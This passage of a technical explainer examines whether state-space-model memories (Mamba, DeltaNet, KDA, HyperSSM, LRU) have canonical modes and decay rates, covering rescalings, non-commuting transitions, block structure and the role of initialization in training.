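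Gu and Dao considered making A depend on the token as well. They left this out for simplicity, arguing that A affects the model only through its product with Δ, and expected similar performance. But if every mode's rate could vary separately, the ratios between rates would no longer be fixed. The rates do vary separately in gated linear attention, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training*. Coordinate 3 may keep more than coordinate 4 at one token and less at the next, so the coordinates have no fixed order from slowest to fastest. At 1.3 billion parameters, this model reached a perplexity of 17.22 on Wikipedia text, compared with 17.06 for Mamba, whose ratios are fixed. The two models also differ in other ways, but this result does not suggest that fixed ratios are a serious handicap.

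### Moving the decay into the write and read maps

So far, the units in which the state is measured have stayed the same throughout the sequence. If they may change with the input, even the rank in speed disappears. Consider a single mode h_t with decay a_t, write weight b_t and read weight c_t:

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t u_t

The output y_t is the mode's content multiplied by the read weight.

Let P_t = a_1 × … × a_t be the total decay up to step t, and define a rescaled state g_t = h_t/P_t. Dividing the recurrence by P_t gives

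g_t = (a_t/P_t) h_(t−1) + (b_t/P_t) u_t

Since P_t = a_t P_(t−1), the factor a_t/P_t equals 1/P_(t−1), and the first term is just g_(t−1). The new recurrence is

g_t = g_(t−1) + (b_t/P_t) u_t

y_t = (c_t P_t) g_t

The rescaled state never decays, because the write and read weights now account for all the forgetting. Here is an example with b_t = c_t = 1:

| Step | Decay a_t | Input | Original state h_t | New write weight 1/P_t | New state g_t | New read weight P_t | Output of both |
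|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 5 | 7 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 10 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

In the original version, the first input contributes 0.4 to the state at step 3 and the second contributes 1. In the new version, they contribute 2 and 5, in the same ratio. Old content matters less because newer content enters with larger weights.

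Other rescalings can give the mode any sequence of nonzero decay factors. They can make a mode with rate −16 decay like one with rate −1, or even grow. Only a decay factor of exactly 0, which resets the mode completely, is unchanged by every rescaling, because zero is zero in any units. Mamba can approach a reset by taking a very large step.

The axes are no longer uniquely determined either. Suppose two modes have decay factors of 0.9 and 0.5. After the rescaling, both have a decay factor of 1, so they share an eigenvalue, and any fixed mixture of them keeps the recurrence diagonal. For example, their sum and difference also stay constant between inputs.

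Only the total effect of each input on each later output remains. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write this effect as a sum over modes, where each term is the product of a write weight, the accumulated decay and a read weight. They treat the terms for each mode as an attention matrix, like those researchers inspect in transformers. Rescaling a mode leaves its matrix unchanged, but mixing modes changes the individual matrices and preserves only their sum. *Priming* (2026) instead constructs a recurrence from the table of input-output effects. A different choice of basis at each step produces a different recurrence with the same table.

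### Equivalence in control theory

For time-varying systems, control theorists let the state transformation change over time too. Writing the old state as T_t times the new one turns the transition A_t into T_t⁻¹A_tT_(t−1). Two systems related in this way are called algebraically equivalent, and *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) also uses this notion for SSMs. The rescaling above is the case where T_t is the number P_t.

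Algebraic equivalence preserves outputs but not stability, since it can turn a decaying state into a growing one. A stricter notion, based on Lyapunov transformations, limits changes to the decay by requiring T_t and its inverse to stay within fixed bounds. A bound in Rochau's paper implies that if the scale of a mode may vary between 1/2 and 2, its total decay over any stretch of text can change by at most a factor of 4. Over 1,000 tokens, this changes the average logarithm of the decay by at most 0.0014 per token, compared with 0.01 for a mode with rate −1 and a step size of 0.01. Over ten tokens, the change can reach 0.14 per token, enough to make the same mode seem to grow.

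Under this stricter notion, a mode's long-run decay is well defined, but its decay at any one token is not. Mixing is also limited, because the coefficient that mixes two modes must be multiplied by roughly the ratio of their decays at every step to keep the recurrence diagonal. If the channel's accumulated step size keeps growing, this coefficient either shrinks toward zero or grows without limit, which the bounds forbid.

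These notions apply to Mamba only once the text is fixed, because the text determines Δ_t, B_t and C_t. In *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, Zubić and Scaramuzza (2026) stress that this makes a selective model different from an ordinary time-varying system. They separate the signal that sets the coefficients from the input that drives the state, even though both come from the same tokens. A Mamba layer corresponds to a different time-varying system for each text. A fixed state transformation works for all texts, while an input-dependent rescaling uses different units for each one.

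### Should input-dependent rescalings count?

The argument for counting them is that they leave the layer's outputs unchanged for every input, so a researcher who sees only inputs and outputs has no grounds for saying which recurrence describes the real memory. Mamba-3 also shows that a practical model can store its state in coordinates that depend on all earlier tokens, since its write and read maps include a running sum of angles.

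The main argument against counting them is that the rescaled recurrence is not a Mamba layer. Mamba computes B_t and C_t from the current token, whereas the rescaled coefficients b_t/P_t and c_tP_t depend on every token so far, so in general no setting of Mamba's trained weights can produce them. Rochau formalizes this by tracking how many recent tokens a layer's coefficients depend on. A fixed change of basis preserves this number, but an input-dependent one may make the coefficients depend on the whole sequence. Even a scale that depends only on the current token would make the transition depend on the previous token too.

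This restriction also makes it possible to determine the decays from the outputs. If a layer's coefficients depend only on the current token, they stay constant when the same token is repeated, and the layer behaves like a time-invariant one. Its outputs then determine the eigenvalue of every mode that is written and read, as long as the eigenvalues differ. Repeating a different token gives the decays for that token. Any two layers of this kind with the same outputs and no redundant modes must therefore have the same decays, up to the order of the modes. The rescaled recurrence is an exception only because its write and read weights keep changing even when the token does not.

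A second argument is that the new write weight, 1/P_t, can overflow. At a rate of −16 and a step size of 0.1, after 56 tokens it exceeds the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent. At a rate of −1 and a step size of 0.01, this takes about 8,900 tokens. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the same rescaling to process many tokens in parallel. To avoid it, they divide the sequence into chunks and work with differences between logarithms where needed.

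However, chunking also weakens the numerical argument, because restarting the rescaling at regular intervals keeps the numbers manageable. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) likewise uses a "decay-normalized frame" to describe its computation within a chunk. The coordinates inside a fast program may therefore differ from those in the model's equations, so researchers who extract hidden states need to check which ones they have.

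The argument from fixed weights is stronger. It shows that the decays are canonical among layers that compute their coefficients from the current token, which is the relevant class for comparing two trained Mamba layers. Recurrences outside this class can produce the same outputs with different decays.

### One mode, different contents

Fixing the units determines how quickly a mode decays, but not what it stores. In the LRU, a mode's write weights are constant, so it always stores the same mixture of channels. In Mamba, the write weight B_(t,i) changes with the token. Consider three cases in which a mode has the same rate and its channel receives the input 1 at three successive tokens. With write weights 1, 0 and 0, the mode stores only the first input, and with 0, 0 and 1 it stores only the last. With 1, −1 and 0, the first two inputs nearly cancel if the steps are equal and small.

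The blog post *Understanding Mamba and selective state-space models as bilinear control systems* simplifies the update by leaving out the exponential and softplus. A mode then receives terms such as u_1² and u_1u_2, where u_1 and u_2 are the inputs of two channels. These products appear because the layer multiplies the channel's input by a write weight that is itself a linear function of the token. If the write weight equals u_1, the inputs 1 and −1 both add 1 to the first channel's mode, so its content shows that an input arrived but not whether it was positive or negative.

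The step size also affects writing, since Mamba multiplies each input by Δ_t. But Bhattacharya points out that this factor is the same for all modes in a channel, so only B_t can write a token to some modes and not others. Experiments on trained models, discussed in a later section, support this division of roles. The read map C_t also varies with context, so the same stored value can raise the output at one token, lower it at the next and have no effect at a third.

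## Transitions that do not commute

In Mamba, each token changes how fast the modes decay, but the modes are the same for every text. In DeltaNet and its successors, each transition matrix has a modal basis, but that basis usually changes from one token to the next, so no fixed coordinates make the whole recurrence diagonal. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists several recent large language models that use Gated DeltaNet and several that use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA).

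### When matrices share an eigenbasis

Two matrices A and M commute if AM = MA. They must commute if they share a modal basis, meaning that one basis diagonalizes both. In that case, A = QΛQ⁻¹ and M = QΓQ⁻¹ with Λ and Γ diagonal, so AM = QΛΓQ⁻¹ and MA = QΓΛQ⁻¹. These products are equal because diagonal matrices commute.

The converse also holds for matrices that can be diagonalized one by one. If Av = λv and the matrices commute, then

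A(Mv) = M(Av) = λ(Mv)

so Mv is either zero or another eigenvector of A with the same eigenvalue. If the eigenvalues of A all differ, Mv must be a multiple of v, which makes v an eigenvector of M as well. If some are equal, M maps each shared subspace to itself, and we can choose axes within it that diagonalize M. Mamba's transitions commute because multiplying them only adds up their step sizes.

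### How DeltaNet erases

DeltaNet stores a table S, as linear attention does. Linear attention only adds to its table. DeltaNet first looks up the value stored under the current key k, which is Sᵀk, and moves it towards the new value v by a fraction β:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t k_t (v_t − S_(t−1)ᵀk_t)ᵀ

Collecting the terms that contain the old table gives

S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) S_(t−1) + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

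Each column of the table is a hidden state in the earlier sense, and all columns share the transition I − βkkᵀ. Keys have length 1, so the transition multiplies the direction k by 1 − β and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. When β = 1, it erases everything stored along k.

Take two tokens with β = 1 and keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their transitions are

[ 0  0 ]

[ 0  1 ]

and

[ 0.64  −0.48 ]

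[ −0.48  0.36 ]

Both transitions have eigenvalues 0 and 1. The eigenvectors of the first are the coordinate axes, while those of the second are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If the state is (1, 1) and the tokens add nothing to it, applying the first transition and then the second gives (−0.48, 0.36). Applying them in the opposite order gives (0, −0.12).

Time constants are also no longer a property of single transitions. Each of these two tokens has a matrix that preserves one direction completely, and neither matrix has an eigenvalue between 0 and 1. But when the tokens alternate, whatever survives the first pair shrinks to 36 percent of its size with each further pair, which gives a time constant of about two tokens.

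Two DeltaNet transitions commute only if their keys are parallel or perpendicular, or if one of them has β = 0, as multiplying them out shows. A shared modal basis would therefore require all keys to come from a single set of perpendicular directions, and a head with 128 state coordinates can have only 128 of these. In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) give the same limit as the reason stored items start to collide in long texts.

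### Adding decay

The successors of DeltaNet combine erasing with decay:

| Model | Transition at one token | What decays separately |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | I − βkkᵀ | Nothing |
| Gated DeltaNet | α(I − βkkᵀ) | Nothing, since α is one number per head |
| KDA | (I − βkkᵀ) Diag(α) | Each coordinate |
| RWKV-7 | Diag(w) − (a⊙κ)κᵀ | Each coordinate |

Here Diag(α) is the diagonal matrix with the entries of α, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The form of KDA follows *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026). *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes the transpose of the transition given here, because its state is transposed. In RWKV-7, κ is the direction the layer reads before erasing, and a sets how much it removes from each coordinate.

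The single number α in Gated DeltaNet changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. As *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes, KDA reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all its decays are equal. If they differ, decaying and erasing may no longer commute even within one token. Siems and colleagues show that they commute only if

βk_ik_j(α_i − α_j) = 0

for every pair of coordinates i and j. So any two coordinates that the key touches must have the same decay.

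With decays of 0.9 and 0.6, β = 1 and the key (0.6, 0.8), the KDA transition is

[ 0.576  −0.288 ]

[ −0.432  0.216 ]

The transition matrix erases the direction (1, 2), even though this is not the direction of the key, because the decay first turns (1, 2) into (0.9, 1.2), which does point along the key. The other eigenvector, (0.8, −0.6), has eigenvalue 0.792 and is not perpendicular to (1, 2).

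Although the first coordinate has a decay of 0.9, it falls from 1 to 0.576 when the state is (1, 0) and to 0.288 when the state is (1, 1), because the erasing step depends on both coordinates. KDA thus has special axes, each with its own decay, but the values along them do not change independently.

Rescaling each coordinate by its accumulated decay, as Hatamizadeh and colleagues do within chunks of tokens, removes the decay but not the erasing.

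### Which coordinate changes remain

A fixed state transformation T turns DeltaNet's transition into

T⁻¹(I − βkkᵀ)T = I − β(T⁻¹k)(Tᵀk)ᵀ

For this to be a DeltaNet transition again, the vectors T⁻¹k and Tᵀk must lie along the same line, so TTᵀk must be a multiple of k. Every key is then an eigenvector of TTᵀ. Because TTᵀ is symmetric, keys with different eigenvalues must be perpendicular. So if the keys span the space and cannot be divided into mutually perpendicular groups, TTᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and T is a rotation or reflection, possibly combined with one scale for the whole state.

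For 128 coordinates, rotations have 8,128 free parameters, about half of the 16,384 that Mamba-2's recurrence leaves. The missing half includes the separate rescaling of coordinates, which was always free in a time-invariant diagonal layer. Doubling the first coordinate in the DeltaNet example with key (0.6, 0.8) gives

[ 0.64  −0.96 ]

[ −0.24  0.36 ]

DeltaNet cannot produce this matrix, because I − βkkᵀ is always symmetric.

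The layer's key computation also removes the rotations. In *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) apply SiLU to each coordinate of the keys and queries, then divide each vector by its length. The division alone would permit rotations, but SiLU generally permits only reorderings of the coordinates, as in Mamba-2. Gated DeltaNet applies the same two operations after a short convolution.

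An earlier version of DeltaNet divided vectors by the sum of their coordinates' absolute values instead of by their length. This sum is 1 for the vector (1, 0) but 1.41 for the same vector turned by 45 degrees, so that version depended on the choice of axes through its normalization as well as its activation. In a 340-million-parameter model with another activation, dividing by the length instead lowered perplexity from 31.1 to 28.0. The paper also compares three activations, but all of them act on each coordinate separately, so the comparison doesn't show whether DeltaNet benefits from having preferred axes.

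In KDA, the recurrence rules out most rotations. When β is 0, only the decay acts. If the decays differ, a permitted transformation can then only reorder and rescale the coordinates, as in any diagonal layer. The erasing step also requires all the scales to have the same magnitude, so only the coordinates' order, their signs and one common scale remain free.

RWKV-7 has no activation on its keys, so its weights can absorb sign flips and reorderings of the coordinates within a head. They generally can't absorb a separate rescaling of each coordinate, because the layer normalizes κ and keeps each entry of a between 0 and 1. Gated DeltaNet-2 similarly gives each coordinate its own erase strength, which would distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions even if all decays were equal.

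### Why designers give up the diagonal

One reason is that a model can replace a single stored item without weakening the others. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh tested this with 1.3-billion-parameter models that had to retrieve one item from a long text. In 8,000-token texts of repetitive filler, DeltaNet succeeded in 98.8 percent of cases and Mamba-2, which can only fade its whole state, in 30.4 percent. In 4,000-token texts of real essays, DeltaNet's memory filled up and it succeeded in only 18.6 percent of cases, against 56.2 percent for Mamba-2. Gated DeltaNet, which can both fade and erase, scored 91.8 percent with the filler and 92.2 percent with the essays.

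The other reason is that the order of changes can matter. If three cups are in the order A, B, C, swapping the first two positions and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Following such changes is called state tracking, and a model also needs it to work out the value of a variable after several lines of code.

If a layer represents each swap by a transition, its memory after many swaps is the product of those transitions. If the transitions commute, the product is the same in any order, so the memory can record how often each swap occurred but not the order of the swaps.

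An ordinary decaying mode does hold some information about order. With λ = 0.9, the inputs 1, 0 leave 0.9 in the state, while 0, 1 leave 1. But an early input's contribution eventually becomes too small to affect the answer. Shikder, Dey and colleagues (2026) prove in *Symmetry in Time* that modes which decay at every token add nothing to what a layer can track over sequences of unlimited length, if the number of possible answers is finite. They also prove that writing inputs into a bounded state does not help. Their proof does not cover modes that decay at some tokens and hold their content at others.

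Their main theorem is about groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a die. A group is commutative if the order of its operations never matters. A layer whose transitions neither grow nor fade can track a group if and only if that group matches the one its transitions generate, possibly after the readout ignores some distinctions. Diagonal layers with real or complex eigenvalues can therefore track only commutative groups, however many modes they have.

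Stacking diagonal layers recovers some of the information about input order that a single layer loses. For the six symmetries of a triangle, one layer can track whether the number of reflections so far is odd, and the next can use that parity to choose between rotating its state by +120 or −120 degrees. Shikder and colleagues prove that no stack of commutative layers can track S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, if every layer below the top has finitely many states.

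Peng and colleagues prove that a single RWKV-7 layer can solve a version of the S5 task. Siems and colleagues use a harder version, in which any permutation of the five items can be an input, and list four layers as sufficient and one layer as insufficient at fixed numerical precision. Proofs that a model can solve a task show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Siems and colleagues also show how to get rotations out of KDA. Ordinary KDA has positive decays, and its eigenvalues are then always real. If the decays may be negative and β may reach 2, one token can reflect the state twice, once along a coordinate axis and once along the key. With the decays (−1, 1) and a key at 45 degrees, the transition is

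[ 0  −1 ]

[ 1  0 ]

which is a quarter turn. Other keys give other angles. *DeltaProduct* (2025) obtains rotations by applying two delta-rule steps per token, which costs more computation. In KDA the second reflection comes from the per-coordinate decay, so the special axes are part of how the model computes. The wider ranges helped small models continue to longer sequences of permutations. In 1.3-billion-parameter language models, however, they gave about the same results as ordinary KDA, so better order tracking has not yet made a clear difference to ordinary text.

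### From modes to blocks

Matrices that do not commute cannot share an eigenbasis, but they may share a subspace that each of them maps to itself, so that what happens inside it never depends on the rest of the state. Shikder and colleagues show that a memory which tracks a group splits completely into such subspaces. Its transitions generate a bounded group, and averaging over this group gives an inner product that every transition preserves. The directions perpendicular to a preserved subspace then also form a preserved subspace, and the splitting can continue until no part can be divided further.

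Each remaining block is a real number, a complex number or a quaternion, or a matrix with entries of one of these types. A quaternion consists of four real numbers and can describe a rotation in three dimensions. Multiplying two quaternions combines their rotations, and the result depends on the order. Transitions that span fewer than four real dimensions always commute, so quaternions and 2 × 2 real matrices are the smallest blocks in which order matters.

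In the diagonal case, each mode is a block of size one. Just as two modes can mix only if they share an eigenvalue, two blocks can mix only if every token acts on them in the same way, up to a change of coordinates inside each block. When no two blocks match in this sense, the blocks are as canonical as modes with distinct eigenvalues, but the coordinates inside a block are not.

The size of the blocks depends on the model. Suppose every transition of a DeltaNet head maps some subspace to itself. A state x in that subspace becomes x − β(k·x)k, so if β and k·x are not zero, k must also lie in the subspace. Each key is therefore either inside the subspace or perpendicular to all of it. Unless the keys fall into two mutually perpendicular sets, the whole head is a single block, and its 128 coordinates have no canonical division into smaller memories. *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) describes such states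 with a learned dictionary of write directions, which a later section discusses.

### HyperSSM

Shikder and colleagues designed HyperSSM to use small blocks. It keeps the form of a selective SSM, but each channel of its state can be a real, complex or quaternion number, or a vector multiplied by a matrix. Multiplication in these systems is associative (the bracketing of the factors does not matter), so the layer can still process many tokens in parallel.

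For S5, the model uses two layers and five state numbers. A sign in the lower layer records whether the rearrangement so far takes an odd or even number of swaps. The quaternion in the upper layer tracks which of the 60 remaining possibilities applies, and these correspond to the rotations of an icosahedron. In one version of the task, the inputs are drawn from 32 rearrangements. The model trained on sequences of 3 to 40 steps, with only the final arrangement as the target. Its best run was correct on all test sequences of up to 1,000 steps. On shorter tests, two earlier models scored 1.07 and 1.23 percent, close to the 0.83 percent expected from guessing.

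Training did not always succeed. Accuracy on the longest sequences averaged 92.3 percent across runs, and some runs on an easier version with 8 inputs never found the solution. The researchers also used the theory to choose the number system for each task in advance. The experiment shows that a small block is enough for S5, but not whether a language model would form such blocks by itself.

### Reading a learned block

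Changing the phase of a complex mode leaves its eigenvalue unchanged, but a change of coordinates in a quaternion block can alter the transitions themselves. Replacing each transition q by uqu⁻¹, for a fixed unit quaternion u, turns all the rotation axes together, so it is not meaningful to say that one token rotates the state about the first axis. The rotation angle of each token and the angles between the axes of different tokens do not change, so researchers can compare them across equivalent models.

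Shikder and colleagues use these quantities in an experiment on a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. Each operation, or gate, rotates the qubit's state on a sphere. They simulated three gates with rotation angles 2 percent too small and axes tilted by 2 degrees. HyperSSM received only the names of the gates in each sequence and learned to predict the final state.

| Quantity | Ideal gates | Simulated imperfect gates | Learned weights |
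|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation angle of gate H | 180° | 176.400° | 176.400° |
| Rotation angle of gate S | 90° | 88.200° | 88.200° |
| Rotation angle of gate T | 45° | 44.100° | 44.100° |
| Angle between the axes of H and S | 45° | 46.643° | 46.643° |

The transition weights give the rotations directly, so no probe was necessary. This is strong evidence that a learned block can be interpretable, although the training targets were simulated states without measurement noise.

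The gyroscope experiment used recordings from a real sensor, which measures how fast an object is turning about three axes. The order of the turns affects the object's final orientation. The model has one quaternion channel, whose rotation at each step is set by Wω + b, where ω holds the three sensor readings. Its only parameters are the nine entries of W and the three of b, so it has no learned readout that could compensate for a change of axes, and the coordinates have a physical meaning. W describes the sensor's scale and misalignment, and b describes its constant error.

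After two minutes, the model's median error was 26.5 degrees, compared with 30.9 for adding up the raw rotations in order. On windows longer than one second, a diagonal complex SSM with 128 state numbers did no better than predicting no rotation. The model's improvement over the raw rotations suggests that W and b capture some of the sensor's calibration. Shikder and colleagues propose checking them against an independent calibration, such as readings taken while the sensor is at rest, but don't report a comparison. They also leave open whether blocks remain this readable in large models that combine them with attention.

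## Whether decay rates are learned or inherited from initialization

The gyroscope model learned its calibration from recordings, but in most diagonal SSMs, designers give every mode a decay rate before training. If training never changes that rate, it reflects the designers' choice and not the data. Mamba, for example, starts one coordinate of each channel at the rate −1 and another at −16. Finding the same ratio in a trained model would not be evidence that modeling language requires memories of those two lengths.

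### How designers choose the starting values

Gu and colleagues give S4D several initializations. S4D-Lin has evenly spaced frequencies. S4D-Inv spaces them by an inverse law that approximates the eigenvalues DSS took from the HiPPO matrix. S4D-Real has no oscillation, and its formula sets Mamba's default decay rates. In the table, n counts modes from 0 and N is the number of real numbers in the state.

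| Start | Continuous-time rate of mode n | Frequencies for N = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| S4D-Lin | −1/2 + iπn | 0 to 97 |
| S4D-Inv | −1/2 + i(N/π)(N/(2n+1) − 1) | 1,283 down to 0.3 |
| S4D-Real | −(n+1) | None |

The LRU starts at random instead. Orvieto and colleagues choose an inner radius r and an outer radius R, then draw each eigenvalue uniformly from the ring between them in the complex plane. The angle is a random number between 0 and 360 degrees, and the size is

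|λ| = √(r² + u(R² − r²))

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. The square root is necessary because the outer part of a ring has more area. If the ring is the full disk of radius 1, half of the modes start with a time constant below 2.9 steps, and only 2 percent have an eigenvalue larger than 0.99 in size. With radii of 0.9 and 1, about 10 percent do. *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models* (2025) uses this second ring for a model whose modes oscillate.

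S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv initialize all the modes in a channel with the same time constant, 2/Δ steps. The step size Δ starts at a random value between 0.001 and 0.1 in each channel, so time constants range from 20 to 2,000 steps across channels before training. In a trained S4D-Lin layer, differences in decay within a channel are therefore a sign of learning, but a wide range of time constants across channels is not. In S4D-Real and Mamba, decay rates already differ within a channel at initialization.

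### Matching modes by their index

A layer computes the same function whatever the order of its modes, but deterministic initialization gives them the same order in every run. Mode 7 of S4D-Lin always starts at a frequency of 7π, or 22.0, and its neighbours start π away. If training moves it to 23.0, it is still closest to its own starting value, so researchers can match it across runs by its index. An LRU's initialization is random, so mode 7 might start slow in one run and fast in the next, and researchers have to match modes by eigenvalue instead.

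Even in S4D, the starting eigenvalues differ between runs because they depend on the channel's random step size as well as the decay rate. Two runs can therefore start mode 7 of channel 12 with the same decay rate but very different time constants.

### Freezing the rates

Gu and colleagues trained S4D with A and B either frozen at their initial values or trainable, which tests whether the model needs to learn its decay rates. The table gives the best accuracy on images presented pixel by pixel and on recordings of spoken words. S4D-LegS is the initialization that DSS uses.

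| Start | Images, frozen | Images, trained | Speech, frozen | Speech, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Lin | 84.96 | 85.75 | 75.58 | 89.56 |
| S4D-Inv | 84.40 | 84.59 | 76.53 | 89.69 |
| S4D-LegS | 84.81 | 85.64 | 77.18 | 88.47 |

Training A and B made little difference on images. In predicting blood oxygen from other medical signals, the models with A and B frozen had slightly smaller errors. On speech, however, training them raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points. Gu and colleagues suspect that the initial step sizes were unsuitable for these recordings and that training A and B helped to compensate.

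The numbers fit this explanation. A mode with the longest starting time constant, 2,000 steps, retains only 0.03 percent of its content over the 16,000 samples of a recording, but 60 percent over the 1,024 pixels of an image.

Guan, Kubota and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Determines Learning Direction*, repeated the comparison on Long Range Arena with six random seeds per condition. They also tested initializations not designed for long memory. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracies on two tasks, Image and Path-X, where guessing gives 10 percent and 50 percent respectively.

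| Start | Image, trained | Image, frozen | Path-X, trained | Path-X, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D-Lin | 86.0–86.8 | 87.1–87.7 | 91.2–92.6 | 92.2–93.3 |
| S4D-Inv | 85.9–86.4 | 86.5–87.3 | 90.3–92.2 | 92.3–93.2 |
| Eigenvalues of a random matrix | 81.5–82.0 | 69.8–73.3 | 84.1–87.7 | 77.3–82.0 |
| Evenly spaced real eigenvalues | 76.8–78.2 | 63.4–68.6 | 50.3–82.0 | 50.4–66.9 |

Freezing the eigenvalues worked slightly better than training them when the initialization was good. Training helped a great deal when the initialization was poor, but the results were still worse than with a good one. However, on ListOps the S4D initializations did slightly better with training, and on text classification a random initialization did about as well as the designed ones.

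### Why training does not repair a poor start

Starting eigenvalues affect accuracy even when the model can train them, which suggests that gradient descent does not always move them where the task needs them. In experiments by Gu and colleagues, starting S4D-Lin's frequencies 100 times too high lowered its accuracy on images by about 8 points. S4D-Inv was even more sensitive. On speech, the same change lowered its accuracy by 52.31 points, and replacing 2n+1 with n+1 in its formula lowered it by 39.84. Drawing S4D-Lin's frequencies at random from their usual range lowered accuracy by only 0.42 points on images and 3.08 on speech, so the overall range seems to matter more than the exact values.

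Training has difficulty lengthening a mode's memory when it is short. An input from j steps ago reaches the output in proportion to λ^j, whose derivative with respect to λ is jλ^(j−1). For an input 100 steps back, this derivative is about 37 if λ = 0.99 but about 10^(−28) if λ = 0.5. The old input therefore contributes almost no gradient toward slowing the fast mode's decay, however useful that input would be.

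Guan and colleagues make a similar argument about the weights that read the state. They measure memory by how accurately a linear readout can reconstruct the input from a given number of steps ago. Where that accuracy is zero, the gradient contains no information about how the target depends on those inputs. Training on Pathfinder, an easier version of Path-X, lengthened the memory of models with poor initializations, but it never became as long as the memory S4D-Lin and S4D-Inv had before training.

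They also prove that this measure of memory depends only on the eigenvalues, and conclude that S4 and S4D are theoretically equivalent. That conclusion does not hold in training, where S4D-Real did about 10 points worse on speech than a standard S4D initialization, even though it has the same eigenvalues as S4's HiPPO matrix.

The initial angles of eigenvalues can also be hard to correct during training. On Path-X, an LRU with normalization and initial angles drawn from the full circle learned to classify its training examples but stayed at chance on new ones. Reducing the initial angles solved the problem. Orvieto and colleagues explain that large angles bias the network towards local patterns because the modes complete many turns over a long sequence. On Path-X, a mode with a 90-degree angle completes about 4,000 turns.

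Decay rates inherited from initialization can still reflect the data indirectly. Orvieto and colleagues tried several inner and outer radii for the initialization and kept those that gave the best accuracy. A decay rate may therefore suit the task even if gradient descent never changed it.

### Why the diagonal form trains better

Orvieto and colleagues also compared a dense linear recurrence with a diagonal one. The diagonal version reached 86.5 percent accuracy on images presented pixel by pixel, compared with 72.2 percent for the dense version, and 58.8 percent on ListOps, compared with 50.4 percent. The two versions can represent essentially the same functions, and their eigenvalues started from the same distribution, so the difference must come from how they train.

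Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, offer an explanation. They start from the observation that a slow mode is extremely sensitive to its eigenvalue, because a small change in λ affects every step that the mode still remembers. For white-noise input of variance 1, they show that the derivative of the state with respect to λ has a mean square of

(1 + λ²)/(1 − λ²)³

The LRU counteracts this in two ways. It learns a parameter ν with λ = exp(−e^ν), which makes equal steps in ν change the time constant by equal percentages, and it scales down the input to slow modes. Applying the formula to three eigenvalues gives these typical sensitivities:

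| Eigenvalue λ | To a change in λ | To a change in ν | To a change in ν, with scaled input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 501 | 5.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.999 | 15,800 | 15.8 | 0.71 |

The diagonal model that scored 86.5 percent used neither remedy, so something else must have helped it. Zucchet and Orvieto point to Adam's separate scaling of each parameter's updates. Suppose the error curves 100 times more steeply along one parameter than along another:

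[ 100  0 ]

[ 0  1 ]

Adam can take small steps in the first parameter and large steps in the second. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives

[ 50.5  49.5 ]

[ 49.5  50.5 ]

The loss is now equally steep along both parameters, so Adam scales their steps equally. The steep direction then requires small steps in both.

Zucchet and Orvieto trained small dense and diagonal networks to imitate a linear system with eigenvalues of magnitude about 0.99. The curvature of the error was about equally extreme in both. In the diagonal networks, though, the directions of sharpest curvature involved only a few parameters, and Adam used larger steps for most of the others. In the dense networks, those directions involved many parameters, and Adam's steps were small throughout.

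This is direct evidence that the modal basis is privileged in training as well as in the layer's equations. Rotating the state leaves the output of a linear recurrence unchanged but can make the recurrence much harder for Adam to train. However, the benefit may come from having small independent groups of coordinates rather than individual modes, since dividing the dense matrix into separate 4 × 4 blocks gave most of the benefit in a related experiment.

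The advantage also shrinks when eigenvalues are close together, because changing one then has nearly the same effect as changing another. The LRU's remedies do not work for angles. As a mode's decay slows, its state becomes more sensitive to its angle, which may partly explain why the LRU could not learn small angles on Path-X by itself.

### How far trained eigenvalues move

*Eigenvalues as a Metric for Memory Dynamics in Sequence Models* (Rickenbach, Trisovic and colleagues, 2025) compares eigenvalues before and after training on five tasks. In S4, most eigenvalues began with magnitudes between 0.5 and 1 and ended concentrated near 1. In the LRU, they often moved away from their initial distribution, most clearly on ListOps and images. The distribution in Mamba-2 also changed substantially. The freezing experiments suggest, however, that these changes may be unnecessary when the initialization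 is good.

In Mamba-2, each eigenvalue depends on both a continuous-time rate and the step size at the current token, so the eigenvalues can change while the rates stay the same. When Rickenbach and colleagues trained a version whose decay used a fixed step size, its eigenvalues stayed near 1 and moved only within a narrow range. This suggests that much of the eigenvalue movement in ordinary Mamba-2 comes from learning when to take large or small steps.

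Designers can also slow changes in the decay rates by lowering the learning rate. Following earlier work, Orvieto and colleagues used a smaller learning rate for the recurrent parameters than for the rest of the network. A decay rate that barely changes in such a setup might have changed more with a larger learning rate.

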